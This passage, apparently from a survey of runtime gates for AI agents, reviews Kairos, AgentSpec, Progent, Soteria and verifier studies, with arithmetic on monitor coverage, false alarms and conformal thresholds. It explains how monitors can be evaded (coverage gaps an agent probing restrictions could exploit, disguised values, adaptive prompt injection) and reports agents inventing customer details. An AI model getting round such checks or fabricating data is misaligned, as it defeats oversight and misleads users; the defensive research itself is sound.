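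The proof does not cover the contents of permitted requests, information hidden in their timing, or tools that bypass the gate. It also takes the declared disclosures as given, so the email assistant's rule on personal data would still depend on a fallible judge. David and colleagues report no experiments, so their work does not show how often such a gate would block legitimate actions.

### Kairos

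The gates described so far must decide on an action as soon as the agent proposes it. Hempel, Loose and colleagues (2026) point out in *KAIROS* that legitimate work and the first step of an attack often look the same at that moment. Their monitor, Kairos, can therefore hold an action's effect until just before it would become irreversible.

The agent runs unmodified inside a small virtual machine. The monitor, outside the machine, controls its connections to the user's files, the network and the user's terminal. If the agent writes and runs a script, the script's effects reach the monitor as file operations and network requests, just as a tool's effects do. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) lists such generated code as a gap in gates that check one step at a time.

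Kairos offers three guarantees, which Hempel and colleagues call confinement:

- Every effect that leaves the virtual machine passes the monitor.
- No effect becomes irreversible before the monitor releases it.
- An effect that the monitor refuses never becomes visible outside.

These hold even for a hostile agent, as long as the virtual machine has no other exits and the monitor and its host work correctly. The company serving the model must also not collude with an attacker, because the agent has an open connection to it. Isolation can fail, as it did at OpenAI before its agents broke into Hugging Face.

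Confinement does not determine which effects the monitor should release. For that, Kairos first applies a policy written by the deployer. It refuses an effect that a rule forbids. It releases an effect if the values that steer it, such as a recipient's address, come from a trusted source and its data may go to that destination. It defers everything else:

- A deferred file change goes into a copy that only the agent can see.
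- If the agent needs only an acknowledgement of a request, the request waits while the agent continues with a stand-in reply.
- If the agent needs the actual answer, the request cannot wait and Kairos has to decide immediately.

A judge, by default another language model, decides whether to allow deferred effects. It receives the user's task, the trace and the origin of each value. It cannot override the policy's refusals.

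Suppose an online guide tells a coding agent to install a script that runs whenever the agent saves a version of its project. Such scripts are often harmless, so Kairos holds the change and lets the agent continue. When the agent next saves a version, the script tries to send out a private key. The policy blocks the request, and the judge now has reason to discard the script. Because it holds a change until there is more evidence to judge it by, Kairos works in practice much like an edit automaton.

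Hempel and colleagues tested Kairos on three prompt injection benchmarks. AgentDojo is the standard one, AgentDyn has more open-ended tasks, and AutoDojo has an attacker that rewrites its instructions over six rounds to get past the defence.

| Benchmark and agent model | Successful attacks, no defence | Successful attacks, Kairos | Tasks completed without an attack, no defence | Tasks completed without an attack, Kairos |
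|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4.1 | 47.0% | 2.7% | 82.7% | 85.1% |
| AgentDyn, GPT-4o | 37.8% | 1.7% | 53.3% | 51.7% |
| AutoDojo, GPT-4o-mini | 52.4% | 8.8% | 66.7% | 65.3% |

Holding effects instead of refusing them made Kairos much more useful. A strict version that refused everything Kairos would have deferred stopped attacks about equally well on AgentDojo, but completed only 42.7% of tasks when there was no attack. Kairos added only about two milliseconds to each file operation and one to each network request. But holding effects caused trouble when later steps depended on them. On AgentDyn, the share of tasks completed during attacks fell from 55.5% without a defence to 37.1% with Kairos.

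The benchmarks simulate their tools inside a single program, so Hempel and colleagues used an adapter to translate tool calls into events for Kairos. These results therefore measure how well the policy and the judge make decisions, but not whether the virtual machine confines the agent. The AutoDojo attacker also learned only whether each attempt had succeeded, and an attacker that knew more about the judge might do better.

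The results provide even less evidence about agents with aims of their own. Kairos identifies a value's source by matching the value against text the agent has read, and its policy relies on the agent not disguising values. An agent that disguised them would still be confined, but Kairos might release effects it should have refused.

### Watching, blocking and coverage

McCann (2026) argues in *The Two Boundaries* that monitoring fails structurally because a monitor is separate from the system it observes. It sees only what that system exposes, and it detects violations after they have happened. But McCann classes a monitor that can block effects as "a governance boundary" rather than a monitor, so the objection applies only to monitors that just watch. For a gate, which can block the agent's actions, being separate from the agent is an advantage because it makes tampering harder. Watching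 can still help by prompting someone to stop the agent.

McCann also calculates what happens when a monitor covers 99% of the ways an agent can act. If each action independently has a 1% chance of falling outside its coverage, the probability that at least one of *n* actions does so is 1 − 0.99^*n*, which is about 10% for 10 actions, 63% for 100 and 99.996% for 1,000. Agents may take hundreds of actions in a single task, so even a 1% gap will probably matter.

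However, this is the probability of an unobserved action, which may or may not be a violation. Suppose that one action in 1,000 is a violation, and that violations are no more likely than other actions to fall in the gap. Each action then has a 0.001% chance of being an unobserved violation, and the chance that 1,000 actions include at least one is about 1%.

The assumption that actions are independent can also fail. An assistant that uses only covered tools will never reach the gap, however many actions it takes, but an agent that looks for a way around restrictions may find the gap quickly and use it repeatedly. In that case, 99% coverage offers much less protection than it seems to.

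The same arithmetic applies to a gate that covers 99% of an agent's routes. It supports complete mediation, but does not by itself favour blocking over watching. McCann proposes building agents whose programs cannot cause effects directly and can only submit descriptions of them to a gate. He says nobody can add this to an existing system as an extra layer. That may be too pessimistic, since Kairos puts a gate around an unmodified agent by closing the other exits from its virtual machine.

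### Several agents under one limit

Complete mediation of each agent does not enforce a limit that several agents share. Suppose a company caps its payments to any one recipient at $1,000 a day and runs three agents, each behind its own gate. On the same day, each agent tries to send $400 to the same recipient. Each gate counts only its own agent's payments, so all three payments are approved and the recipient gets $1,200.

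In *Global Coherence*, Heng (2026) reports that a team of three agents sharing a budget of 20 command runs exceeded it in all five trials. When the agents could see the running count, they still went over in four of five trials. When the harness kept the count and blocked the 21st command, the team stayed within budget every time, and its average progress on the task did not fall. Five trials is a small sample, but a gate that keeps the shared count enforces the limit by blocking any command that would exceed it.

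One solution is therefore a single ledger. *AI Alignment as a Systems Problem* (Gopinath, 2026) proposes a design in which a parent component checks the agents' joint steps against shared rules. The ledger must check the total and record the new payment in one operation. Otherwise, if two gates read a total of $400 at the same time, each will calculate that another $400 brings it to $800. Both will approve, and the total will reach $1,200.

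The alternative is to divide the limit among the agents, as *Agent Contracts* (2026) does with budgets for computing resources. If the individual limits add up to no more than the shared limit, the agents' gates don't need to communicate. But an agent limited to $333 cannot make a $400 payment, even on a day when the others spend nothing.

Agents that start other agents complicate both solutions. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* leaves open how a sub-agent's violations should count towards an organisation's overall budget. Dobrin and Chmiel did not analyse cases in which one agent's actions weaken the controls on another.

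If the three agents belong to different companies, they may not share a ledger. The recipient's bank might be the only party that sees all three payments.

### Who else could run the gate

In Dobrin and Chmiel's design and in Kairos, the deployer sets the policy and controls the gate. This protects the deployer from its agent, but everyone else has to trust the deployer. A third party can avoid this by running a gate on a path it controls.

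| Who runs the gate | What it could cover | What the deployer must grant |
|---|---|---|
| Bank or website operator | Actions on its own service | Nothing beyond using the service |
| Hosting company | The agent's files and network traffic | Control of every exit from the agent's machine, and permission to decrypt its traffic |
| Independent broker | Every system that accepts only the broker's credentials | The agent's own passwords and keys |
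| Model developer | Tool requests from the model, but not everything a script does once it runs | Use of a model that the developer serves, and software that runs only the requests it approves |

The broker in *Sovereign Execution Broker* (2026) works this way for cloud services. The agent holds no permanent credentials, and the systems it acts on accept only the broker's. Both the deployer and those systems must cooperate, because the agent could bypass the broker with a forgotten password that still worked. *Authority-Inference Separation in Agentic Finance* (2026) describes temporary permissions that each cover one exact action, so the email assistant could not use approval for a $200 transfer to send $250.

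A hosting company could run something like Kairos, but the company could then read its customer's data, because Kairos decrypts the agent's web traffic to check it.

A bank needs no such access, but it often cannot tell a transfer the user wanted from one an attacker induced. Heng proves that if two situations look identical to a decision-maker, and no action is right in both, then no decision rule can always be right, however intelligent the decision-maker. In one of Heng's experiments, a language model solved all 40 tasks when it could see the event that determined the answer. Without seeing that event, it solved between 12 and 17, regardless of how it reasoned or voted. Guessing would have solved about 13.

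### What signed records show an outsider

A third party that does not run the gate may still be able to check its records. In Dobrin and Chmiel's design, the deployer signs the log with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can verify the signatures. An outsider can then detect whether someone without the private key has altered or deleted entries, without needing access to the deployer's machines. An outsider who also has the policy and the original requests can compare the kernel's decisions with those it should have made. This would expose a compromised kernel that approved everything, but the deployer may consider its policy and requests confidential.

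The log does not record actions that bypass the kernel. The program that searches for such actions runs on the deployer's side, so outsiders have to trust its results. Dobrin and Chmiel require entries only for allowed actions, so the log may not show how often the agent attempted something forbidden. An entry shows that the kernel allowed an action, but not that the action took effect. In their tests, Dobrin and Chmiel did not confirm that authorised changes persisted.

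Signatures offer less protection against a dishonest deployer. A deployer can sign a harmful policy, and Dobrin and Chmiel say the kernel would not prevent this, though outsiders could detect it. They plan to require approval from several people. A deployer that controlled all the keys could also produce a second, cleaner log with valid signatures. An evaluator could catch this only by collecting signed summaries of the log while the agent was working, because a log requested after an incident might already be the replacement.

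## Writing the rules, and what happens after a block

Even a gate that no agent can bypass enforces only the rules written for it. Those rules may be wrong, and a correct rule still does not determine what the agent should do after the gate blocks an action.

### A rule in AgentSpec

Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AGENTSPEC*, introduced a small language for writing rules about agents. Each rule has three working parts. The trigger names the event that brings the rule into play, such as a proposed transfer. The check is a list of yes-or-no tests, called predicates, and the rule applies only if all of them come out true. The enforcement line says what happens then. In this form, the email and payments assistant's cap of $500 a day per recipient looks like this:

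```
rule @daily_cap
trigger Transfer
check exceeds_daily_cap(500)
enforce stop
end
```

A programmer has to supply the predicate `exceeds_daily_cap` as an ordinary function that returns true when the transfer would take the recipient's total for the day above the cap. AgentSpec gives each predicate the user's request and the trace of the current task, but transfers that the assistant made earlier that day in other tasks also count towards the cap. The function therefore has to look up the day's total in a record that is kept across tasks.

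The enforcement line can take four values:

- `stop` ends the whole task.
- `user_inspection` asks the user whether to go ahead.
- `invoke_action` runs an action that the rule's writer chose in advance.
- `llm_self_examine` tells the model which rule its plan broke and has it propose something else.

This choice changes what the rule means. With `stop`, an assistant paying four invoices would leave the last two unpaid if the second went over the cap. With `user_inspection`, $500 becomes the amount above which the user has to confirm, rather than a cap.

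The rule on personal data is just as short. It triggers on an email and checks whether its text contains personal data and whether the recipient is missing from the approved list. AgentSpec leaves the hard part, recognising personal data, to whoever writes the predicate.

### How AgentSpec performed

Wang and colleagues tested hand-written rules on three kinds of agent. Without the rules, an agent controlling a robot arm carried out hazardous instructions in nine of ten hazard categories, at rates of up to 78.57%. With the rules, it carried out none, but its success on harmless tasks fell from 58.62% to 54.26%. A self-driving system with rules obeyed traffic law in every run of eight scenarios designed around violations.

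The third agent wrote and ran code in response to 750 risky instructions, and Wang and colleagues report that the rules caught over 90% of unsafe programs. By their counts, the agent tried to run 422 programs and the rules flagged 333 of them, or 79%. The share rises to 91% without two categories in which the agent's code did not contain the fault the instructions asked for. In one of the remaining categories, the rules flagged only 3 of 25 programs. Wang and colleagues read the flagged programs and judged 58 of the 333 harmless. Because every instruction was risky, the test does not measure how often the rules would interrupt ordinary programming.

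Evaluating the predicates took about three milliseconds, which is negligible next to the code agent's average run of 25 seconds. But Wang and colleagues wrote the code agent's rules from descriptions of the same risks that the test contained, so a deployer who has to guess what an agent might do wrong should expect worse results. AgentSpec also runs inside the agent's own software, so it has the weaknesses of any check in the harness.

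### Granting only what the task needs

The rules above forbid particular actions and allow everything else, whereas the principle of least privilege gives an agent only the access its current task requires. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) notes that agents typically have the same access to all their tools whatever the task. A developer can write the access policy for ordinary software, but an agent may have only a user, who types a request and may know nothing about security.

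*Progent* (2025) offers a language for writing rules that allow or forbid a tool call depending on the values passed to the tool. The rules can also specify a fallback for when the gate blocks a call. A language model can write new rules for each request. For example, if the user asks the assistant to pay Ana's invoice, the rules might allow one transfer to Ana and no emails.

The amount is harder, because nobody knows it until the assistant has opened the invoice. Progent therefore lets a model revise the rules as results come in, so the text of an invoice can influence what the agent may do. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) explains that an attacker would have to mislead the model in two separate prompts, one that decides whether the rules need changing and one that changes them. The defence still depends on a language model ignoring malicious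 instructions in what it reads. Writing the rules by hand avoids that dependence, but people also make mistakes when they write rules.

### Enforcing the wrong rule

Wang and colleagues also had OpenAI's o1 model write AgentSpec rules. Its rules stopped 87.26% of risky programs in cases it had not seen. For the robot, they report a precision of 95.56% and a recall of 70.96%, meaning that the rules were usually right when they intervened but missed more than a quarter of the hazards. Some of the rules were plainly not what anyone wanted:

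- To prevent harmful spills, the model banned pouring altogether, so the robot could not water a plant.
- To keep a car below 30 km/h in fog or rain, it wrote a limit that applied only in the fast lane.
- To protect critical configuration files, it protected the ones that its examples had named.

A gate can enforce all three of these rules without error, and so be sound in Ray's sense. The ban on pouring would probably come to light within a day, because the robot's owner would notice the dead plants. The other two mistakes are worse because nothing visibly goes wrong, and the log shows perfect compliance, until a car speeds in the slow lane. The payments assistant could have the same problem. If a model turned the daily cap into a limit of $500 per transfer, the gate would allow ten transfers of $500 in an afternoon. A deployer who tested it with a single transfer of $600 would see the gate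 block the transfer as intended.

*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a systematic review of 38 studies on specifying, verifying and enforcing rules for agents, identifies specification as the bottleneck. Its main figure is that only 24.8% to 34.2% of machine translations from plain language into a formal planning language were semantically correct, meaning that they described the same problem as the text.

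The figure comes from *Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues, 2024), which tested whether models could translate written descriptions of simple planning problems, such as stacking blocks, into a starting state and goal in the formal language. A checker turned each answer and the correct translation into graphs and tested whether they matched. Without any training for the task, OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote valid syntax 96.1% of the time and a solvable problem 94.4% of the time, but only 24.8% of its answers were correct. The best model with extra training reached 34.2%. Roughly 70% of GPT-4o's answers therefore described the wrong problem but would have passed a test of whether planning software could solve them.

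These percentages probably say little about current models, since GPT-4o dates from 2024. The test also covered only three toy domains, and the task was to produce planning problems, not safety rules. Dantas and colleagues cite a closer comparison that used temporal logic, a formal language for rules about the order of events. Accuracy there ranged from 44.4% to 86.11%, depending on how the system resolved ambiguities.

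The review rates the certainty of the planning-language figure as "Very Low", the bottom of the four-step GRADE scale that medical researchers use, which means the true value is likely to be substantially different. Seven of the review's nine main claims get this rating, including the claim that runtime enforcement achieves full compliance in closed domains, which rests on AgentSpec and one other system. No claim gets the top rating. A single reviewer selected the studies, and a later check found 11 relevant ones that the review had left out.

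Rules that people write in code can fail too. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, tested several small gates on an airline's simulated booking system and compared every block with the correct way of completing the task. The cancellation gate blocked 161 times, always correctly. The baggage-change gate blocked 42 times, and 40 of those blocks stopped something the agent should have done. Both gates were deterministic, so the baggage gate would make the same mistakes every time.

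### The verifier tax

Even if the rules are right and the gate applies them well, the deployer still wants the work done. *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) measures the safe success rate, the share of tasks that an agent completes correctly without breaking any constraint. It uses τ-bench, a benchmark in which the agent handles customer service for an airline or a shop, with tools that change a simulated database, while another model plays the customer. For instance, the agent must confirm who the customer is before changing anything and get explicit approval before an irreversible transaction.

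Sah and colleagues ran 50 airline tasks and 115 retail tasks three times each with two small open models. GPT-OSS-20B had up to 15 turns per task and GLM-4-9B up to 30. Each model worked in three configurations: on its own, with a planner and a verifier that checked actions for general correctness, and with a verifier that also had the company's rules. The verifier was the same language model with different instructions. If it rejected three proposals in one turn, the third went ahead anyway, which happened in only 28 of 1,980 runs.

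| Model and tasks | All successes, no verifier | Safe successes, no verifier | All successes, verifier with rules | Safe successes, verifier with rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% | 0.0% | 23.3% | 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 21.2% | 0.0% | 21.5% | 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% | 0.7% | 25.3% | 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 4.9% | 2.6% | 5.5% | 2.9% |

Verifiers intercepted 94.1% of the rule-breaking proposals that GPT-OSS-20B made on retail tasks. But the safe success rate reached 5% in only one of the study's twelve combinations of model, tasks and configuration. That combination was GLM-4-9B on airline tasks with the general verifier, at 5.3%.

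The verifier did not cause the low safe success rate (SSR), which was close to zero without it. The table shows no fall in SSR, although Dantas and colleagues list the finding as "Enforcement reduces SSR". Agents with a verifier processed 2.0 to 2.8 times as much text as those without one, and some of the increase came from the planner.

Most successes were unsafe because the agents made things up. An audit script found invented details in 93.7% of GPT-OSS-20B's retail runs. In one run without a verifier, the customer was reluctant to give identifying details, so the agent made some up and the lookup tool accepted them.

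These numbers are hard to reconcile with an interception rate of 94.1%. Of the 21.5 percentage points of retail success, 20.9 were unsafe, which would not have happened if the verifier had stopped nearly everything the audit counted as a violation. The interception rate and the audit probably counted different things. Sah and colleagues acknowledge that a verifier that only reads text cannot reliably tell whether an identifier came from the company's records or was made up by the model. They propose that ordinary code should refuse any identifier that has not appeared in an earlier tool result.

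Sah and colleagues attribute most failures after a block to the agents, which they say could not find a permitted way forward. GPT-OSS-20B completed only about 21% of airline tasks after an intervention, and it never succeeded in retail after the verifier rejected an action on safety grounds, though there were just three such cases. But runs in which the verifier rejected something and no tool returned an error succeeded 18.7% of the time, against 21.3% for runs with neither problem. On these figures, the blocks did little harm, and the agents were weak even without them. In a separate test, doubling GPT-OSS-20B's limit to 30 turns raised its retail success by only two percentage points, and extending the limit to 80 added nothing more.

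### Checking the records before a change

Blocking can also make an agent more successful. Reddy and colleagues studied τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench, whose airline tools carry out any well-formed request even if the airline's policy forbids it. When an agent cancels a booking that the policy protects, both the tool and the agent report success. In 78% of failures with OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, the database ended up wrong but no tool had returned an error.

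Reddy and colleagues' gates read the database before each change but cannot write to it. If an agent tries to cancel a booking, the gate looks up the fare, the insurance, the time of purchase and whether the customer has already flown part of the trip. It then allows the cancellation or refuses it and gives a reason. Four such gates raised GPT-4o-mini's success rate from 29.6% to 42.0%, and a second set of runs showed almost the same gain. The newer GPT-5.2's rate rose from 61.2% to 71.6%, but they did not repeat that test.

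Success rose because a wrongful cancellation makes the task fail permanently, whereas an agent can still recover from a refusal. Customers' lies also had no effect on the gates, because the gates check the record rather than the customer's account. In one task, the customer lies to get a forbidden cancellation. Agents with the gates handled it correctly in all 16 runs, and agents without them did so in at most one of 16.

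The method works only for rules that a program can check using the database and the proposed action. It added nothing on retail tasks, where the tools already refuse forbidden requests. In one airline task, the agent kept running into the same refusal and failed all five attempts. Reddy and colleagues wrote the gates and tested them on the same 50 tasks, and they did not check whether stating the same rules more forcefully in the prompt would have worked as well. They also let an action through if a gate crashes, whereas Dobrin and Chmiel's kernel blocks it. Letting the action through avoids needless blocks in a benchmark but would be a poor choice for payments.

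### Replacing a refused action

Refusing to act is sometimes dangerous. An agent steering a car towards an obstacle cannot make the situation safe by declining to steer. In *From Refusal to Recovery*, Pandya, Bland and colleagues trained a guardrail that replaces a dangerous action with a safer one.

Their method comes from control theory, the mathematics of steering physical systems. Let *ℓ*(*s*) be the margin of safety in state *s*, such as the car's distance from the nearest obstacle, with a negative value meaning a crash. The value of a situation *z* is then

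*V*(*z*) = max over policies of ( min over time of *ℓ*(*s*) ).

*V* is the closest the car will ever come to a crash if it does everything it can to avoid one. A negative *V* means a crash is already unavoidable. The guardrail estimates *V* for each action the agent proposes. If the value is positive, the action goes ahead. Otherwise the guardrail takes the action with the highest value. It learns both to estimate *V* and to choose replacement actions by trial and error in a simulator, so it tends to step in while a crash can still be avoided.

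When the guardrail drove a simulated car by itself, it reached the goal safely in 77.3% of runs, compared with 85.2% for a version that had access to the exact state of the world. It tended to overestimate its ability to recover, recognising as unsafe only 56% of the actions from which it could not. In an online shop, where the guardrail had to get a full cart under $50 by removing at most five items, it succeeded with seven of eight carts. Llama-3.1-8B, an open model without this training, succeeded with five. In one case it removed cheap items first and reached the checkout with $118.98 of goods still in the cart. GPT-4o also succeeded with seven without special training, so a capable general model may already be able to recover in familiar situations.

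Guardrails that can only give advice work less well. When a simulated driver acted only on advice that sounded urgent, one such guardrail raised safe arrivals from 26.4% to 41.6%, but 57.1% of runs still failed.

Pandya and colleagues' method needs a fixed rule and a realistic simulator, and few deployers have a simulator of their own business. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* describes a lighter approach called Agent-C, which makes the model generate a permitted tool call instead of a forbidden one. Agent-C raised GPT-5's compliance from 83.7% to 100% and its task completion from 66.1% to 70.6%.

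Replacing a blocked action is also difficult because a good recovery and a workaround can look the same. If the $500 daily cap blocks a $900 rent payment, the assistant could send $500 today and $400 tomorrow. That complies with the cap, but whether it is helpful or evasive depends on why the user set the cap.

### Verifying the plan first

*SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) has the agent write a complete plan before it calls any tool. The plan is a small program with branches, such as "look up the flight booking, and cancel it if the customer bought it less than 24 hours ago". A program verifier called Dafny then checks that every path through the plan follows the rules, that each tool call has valid inputs and that the plan cannot get stuck. If the airline also requires a check that the customer has not yet flown, the verifier rejects this plan and returns the missing requirement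 to the agent. If the plan still fails after eight retries, the agent goes ahead with the best plan it has.

The agent may still depart from its plan, so a gate also checks every tool call. When the gate blocks a call, the agent can consult the plan to see which steps remain open. Planning ahead also helps with duties that a gate cannot enforce by blocking. One benchmark requires the agent to read back every file it writes, and Soteria can reject a plan that omits this step.

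He and colleagues tested four models on 207 tasks from three benchmarks. The third, Toolathlon, involves long tasks with files and documents. The table compares Soteria's safe success rate with the best of four alternatives: AgentSpec, two other guardrails and no guardrail.

| Model | Airline, best alternative | Airline, Soteria | Retail, best alternative | Retail, Soteria | Toolathlon, best alternative | Toolathlon, Soteria |
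|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 50.0% | 60.0% | 20.2% | 35.1% | 2.3% | 11.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 36.0% | 62.0% | 38.6% | 45.6% | 2.3% | 16.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 30.0% | 70.0% | 31.6% | 56.1% | 4.7% | 9.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 56.0% | 88.0% | 46.5% | 90.4% | 11.6% | 18.6% |

On average, Soteria had 1.7 times the success rate of the best alternatives, and it had no violations. It cost more on the customer service tasks, where it makes a new plan at each turn of the conversation. With Opus 4.6, an airline task cost about $0.80, compared with $0.32 without a guardrail.

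The same experiment is better evidence of a verifier tax than the study that coined the term. On retail tasks with Opus 4.6, each of the three rival guardrails lowered safe success, from 46.5% without a guardrail to between 29.8% and 38.6%, while Soteria nearly doubled it. Strict enforcement can therefore coexist with a high rate of safe success, at least for a strong model on well-defined tasks.

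The results from He and colleagues don't show that Soteria would have prevented the failures of the agents that Sah and colleagues tested. Without a guardrail, Opus 4.6 completed 52% of the airline tasks safely, while GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B completed almost none, and He and colleagues tested neither of those two models. The two studies also used different rules and different versions of the benchmark.

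It is also unclear how much the verified plans contributed. He and colleagues added Soteria's parts one at a time on the airline tasks. With GPT-5.4-mini, an unverified plan gave 13 violations, and a verified plan built from reusable parts still gave 12. Violations fell to zero only when they added the gate, which also raised safe success from 50% to 60%. They did not test the gate without a plan, so it is plausible but untested that the plan helps guide the agent after a block.

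Soteria can guard against invented details with rules that require a value to come from an earlier lookup. For example, a rule can require a refund to be based on the amount in the booking record. This is close to the check that Sah and colleagues propose.

He and colleagues found no violations, but they counted violations against the same rules that the gate enforced, so the result depends on whether those rules were right. A language model drafted the rules from the written policies, and people then went through each policy clause by clause, which took a few hours per benchmark. He and colleagues still found wrong and missing rules while auditing their results, and corrected them. Rules are harder to check for an email and payments assistant, because its user usually has only a rough idea of what it should never do, not a written policy like an airline's.

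## How reliable a monitor is when it has to judge

The email assistant's rule on personal data needs a judge, because an email such as "Maria can't make Thursday, it's her third session this month" may reveal an illness without containing any word a filter would catch. The judge is usually a language model that gives each proposed action a suspicion score, and the gate blocks any action whose score reaches a threshold.

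The miss rate of a gate of this kind is the share of violating actions it lets through, and its false-block rate is the share of permitted actions it blocks.

### The trade-off between misses and false blocks

Lowering the threshold reduces misses but increases false blocks. The trade-off curve, which statisticians call the ROC curve, gives the lowest false-block rate that a gate can achieve at each miss rate. Ray uses a simulated judge whose scores follow two bell curves of equal width, with the violations centred 2.5 standard deviations above the permitted actions. The cost of each miss rate follows from the shape of the curves:

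| Miss rate | False-block rate |
|---|---|
| 20% | 5% |
| 5% | 20% |
| 1% | 43% |
| 0.25% | 62% |

This is a good judge. It would score a random violation above a random permitted action 96% of the time. But to miss only one violation in 400, the gate would have to refuse most permitted actions.

Using the same scores more cleverly would not help. Suppose a judge can only sort emails into red, amber and green. Red gets 80% of the violations and 5% of the permitted emails, amber gets 15% and 25%, and green gets 5% and 70%. The gate should block red first and then amber, because that order catches the most violations for each permitted email blocked. Blocking only red gives a 20% miss rate and a 5% false-block rate, and adding amber changes these to 5% and 30%. Any other rule based on the three colours blocks them in a worse order. Ray applies this old result by the statisticians Jerzy Neyman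 and Egon Pearson to gates: no rule or wrapper can get below the best curve for the information it uses.

The gate can improve only if the judge has more information or makes better use of what it has. Ray tested both with 123 pairs of tool calls. The calls in each pair were identical and followed the same instruction, but the instruction came from the user in one case and from untrusted tool output in the other. A judge that sees only the call can do no better than chance. Showing the judges where the instruction came from helped some much more than others. With this information, a model with 7 billion parameters gave the unauthorised call the higher score in 116 pairs. A 3-billion model did so in 15 pairs and a 0.5-billion model in none, with ties in all the others.

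Larger models are not reliably better judges. On the InjecAgent benchmark, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model was much worse than a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model at telling violations from permitted actions.

Researchers often summarise a judge by its AUC, the probability that it scores a random violation above a random permitted action. This can be misleading because a gate uses only one threshold, usually one at which false alarms are rare. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, Gao (2026) tested monitors that use a model's internal activations to predict whether the model will obey a malicious instruction it has just read. One monitor had an AUC of 0.92 but, at the threshold set for a 5% false-alarm rate, caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed at least once in ten attempts. This can happen despite a high AUC because a few harmless cases with very high scores can push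 the threshold above nearly all the violations. On two other datasets, the best monitors of the same type caught 64% and 72% of positive cases at the 5% setting.

### Errors over many actions

Misses accumulate over a task, like the gaps in coverage that McCann describes. If a gate misses 5% of violations and an agent attempts 20, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%.

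The 64% figure assumes that the misses are independent and that all 20 actions are violations. If each action has only a 1% chance of being a violation, the figure falls to about 1%. If the misses are perfectly correlated, because the agent keeps repeating an email that the judge either always catches or always misses, it stays at 5%. The 64% figure fits an agent that varies its attempts and keeps trying after each block.

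Stopping the agent at the first block would also reduce the figure to 5%, because a violation could then get through only if the gate missed the first attempted violation. But false alarms accumulate just as misses do. Gao calculates that a 5% false-alarm rate gives a 64% chance of at least one false alarm in 20 harmless opportunities. A deployer who stopped the agent at every block would therefore end most harmless 20-step tasks early.

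Violations are also rare in ordinary use, so most of a monitor's alarms can be false even if it rarely makes mistakes. Suppose that one action in 10,000 is a violation, and that a monitor detects 95% of violations and raises false alarms on 1% of permitted actions. In a million actions, it would detect 95 of the 100 violations and raise 9,999 false alarms, so fewer than 1% of its alarms would be genuine. For half of them to be genuine, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 10,500 permitted actions.

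Tests often hide this problem because they contain so many violations. If one in ten actions were a violation, 91% of the same monitor's alarms would be genuine. In ordinary use, a reviewer would dismiss about a hundred false alarms for each real one, and might well dismiss the real one too.

### The conformal certificate

A low miss rate in a test may be luck, so a deployer would like a guarantee. Conformal methods, which Vladimir Vovk and his collaborators began developing in the late 1990s, use past examples to set a threshold that comes with one. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, extended these methods to a wider range of errors, and Ray applies the extended version to gates. It works as follows:

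1. Collect *n* actions known to be violations, and have the judge score each one.
2. Choose the highest acceptable miss rate, *τ*.
3. Multiply *n* + 1 by *τ* and round down to a whole number, *k*.
4. Set the threshold at the *k*th lowest score. If *k* is zero, block everything.

With 99 examples and a target of 5%, *k* is 5, so the gate blocks every action that scores at least as high as the fifth-lowest violation. If the next violation resembles the 99 examples, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. The gate misses it only if it takes one of the lowest five places, which has at most a 5% chance of happening.

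This resemblance is called exchangeability, which means that the new violation could swap places with any example without changing the probabilities. The argument needs no other assumption about the judge. A poor judge can get the same certificate as a good one, but it gives some violations very low scores, which lowers the threshold and makes the gate refuse many permitted actions.

*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) presents the guarantee as an average over both the new case and the choice of calibration examples. A deployer who by chance collects unrepresentative examples may therefore have a miss rate above the certified level.

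### How many examples a certificate needs

Suppose the assistant takes 20 actions in an episode (one task from start to finish), and the deployer wants at most a 5% chance that any violation gets through. A miss rate of 0.25% per action is low enough, because the chance of at least one miss is never more than the sum of the chances for each action, which is 20 × 0.25% = 5%. This holds even if the misses are correlated.

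The gate blocks everything unless *k* is at least 1. That requires (*n* + 1) × 0.0025 ≥ 1, so the deployer needs at least 399 examples of violations. With exactly 399, the threshold is the lowest score among them, so a single violation with a low score from the judge could make the gate block most of the agent's work.

Examples of violations may also be hard to find. If the agent breaks the rule once in 10,000 actions, the deployer would have to review about four million actions to collect 399 violations. Writing the examples by hand takes much less work, but there is less reason to think real violations will resemble them.

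Some deployers will want a stronger guarantee than one that holds on average. Gao requires 95% confidence that a threshold meets its target. For a 5% limit on false alarms, this takes at least 59 independent harmless cases. One of Gao's four datasets had only 23, so the procedure set no threshold and the monitor never raised an alarm. By the same formula, 95% confidence that the miss rate is at most 0.25% would take 1,197 violations, three times as many as the average guarantee needs.

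Ray also describes a way to avoid dividing the risk among steps. The deployer calibrates on whole episodes and counts an episode as a failure if any violation in it would have got through. A 5% target then needs only 19 calibration episodes. But future episodes must resemble the calibration episodes as wholes, which is a stronger assumption. The certificate also means little if violations are rare. If only 1% of episodes contain a violation, a gate that allowed everything would meet the 5% target.

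A certificate may also average over fields where violations do unequal harm. Rahman, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Aggregate Risk*, point out that an attacker who influences the body of an email may do little harm, while one who changes the recipient or the account number can do a lot. Target fields like these made up about 12% of all fields in their data. A guarantee that violations get through in at most 1% of all fields therefore allows a rate of about 8% in the target fields, if every violation falls there.

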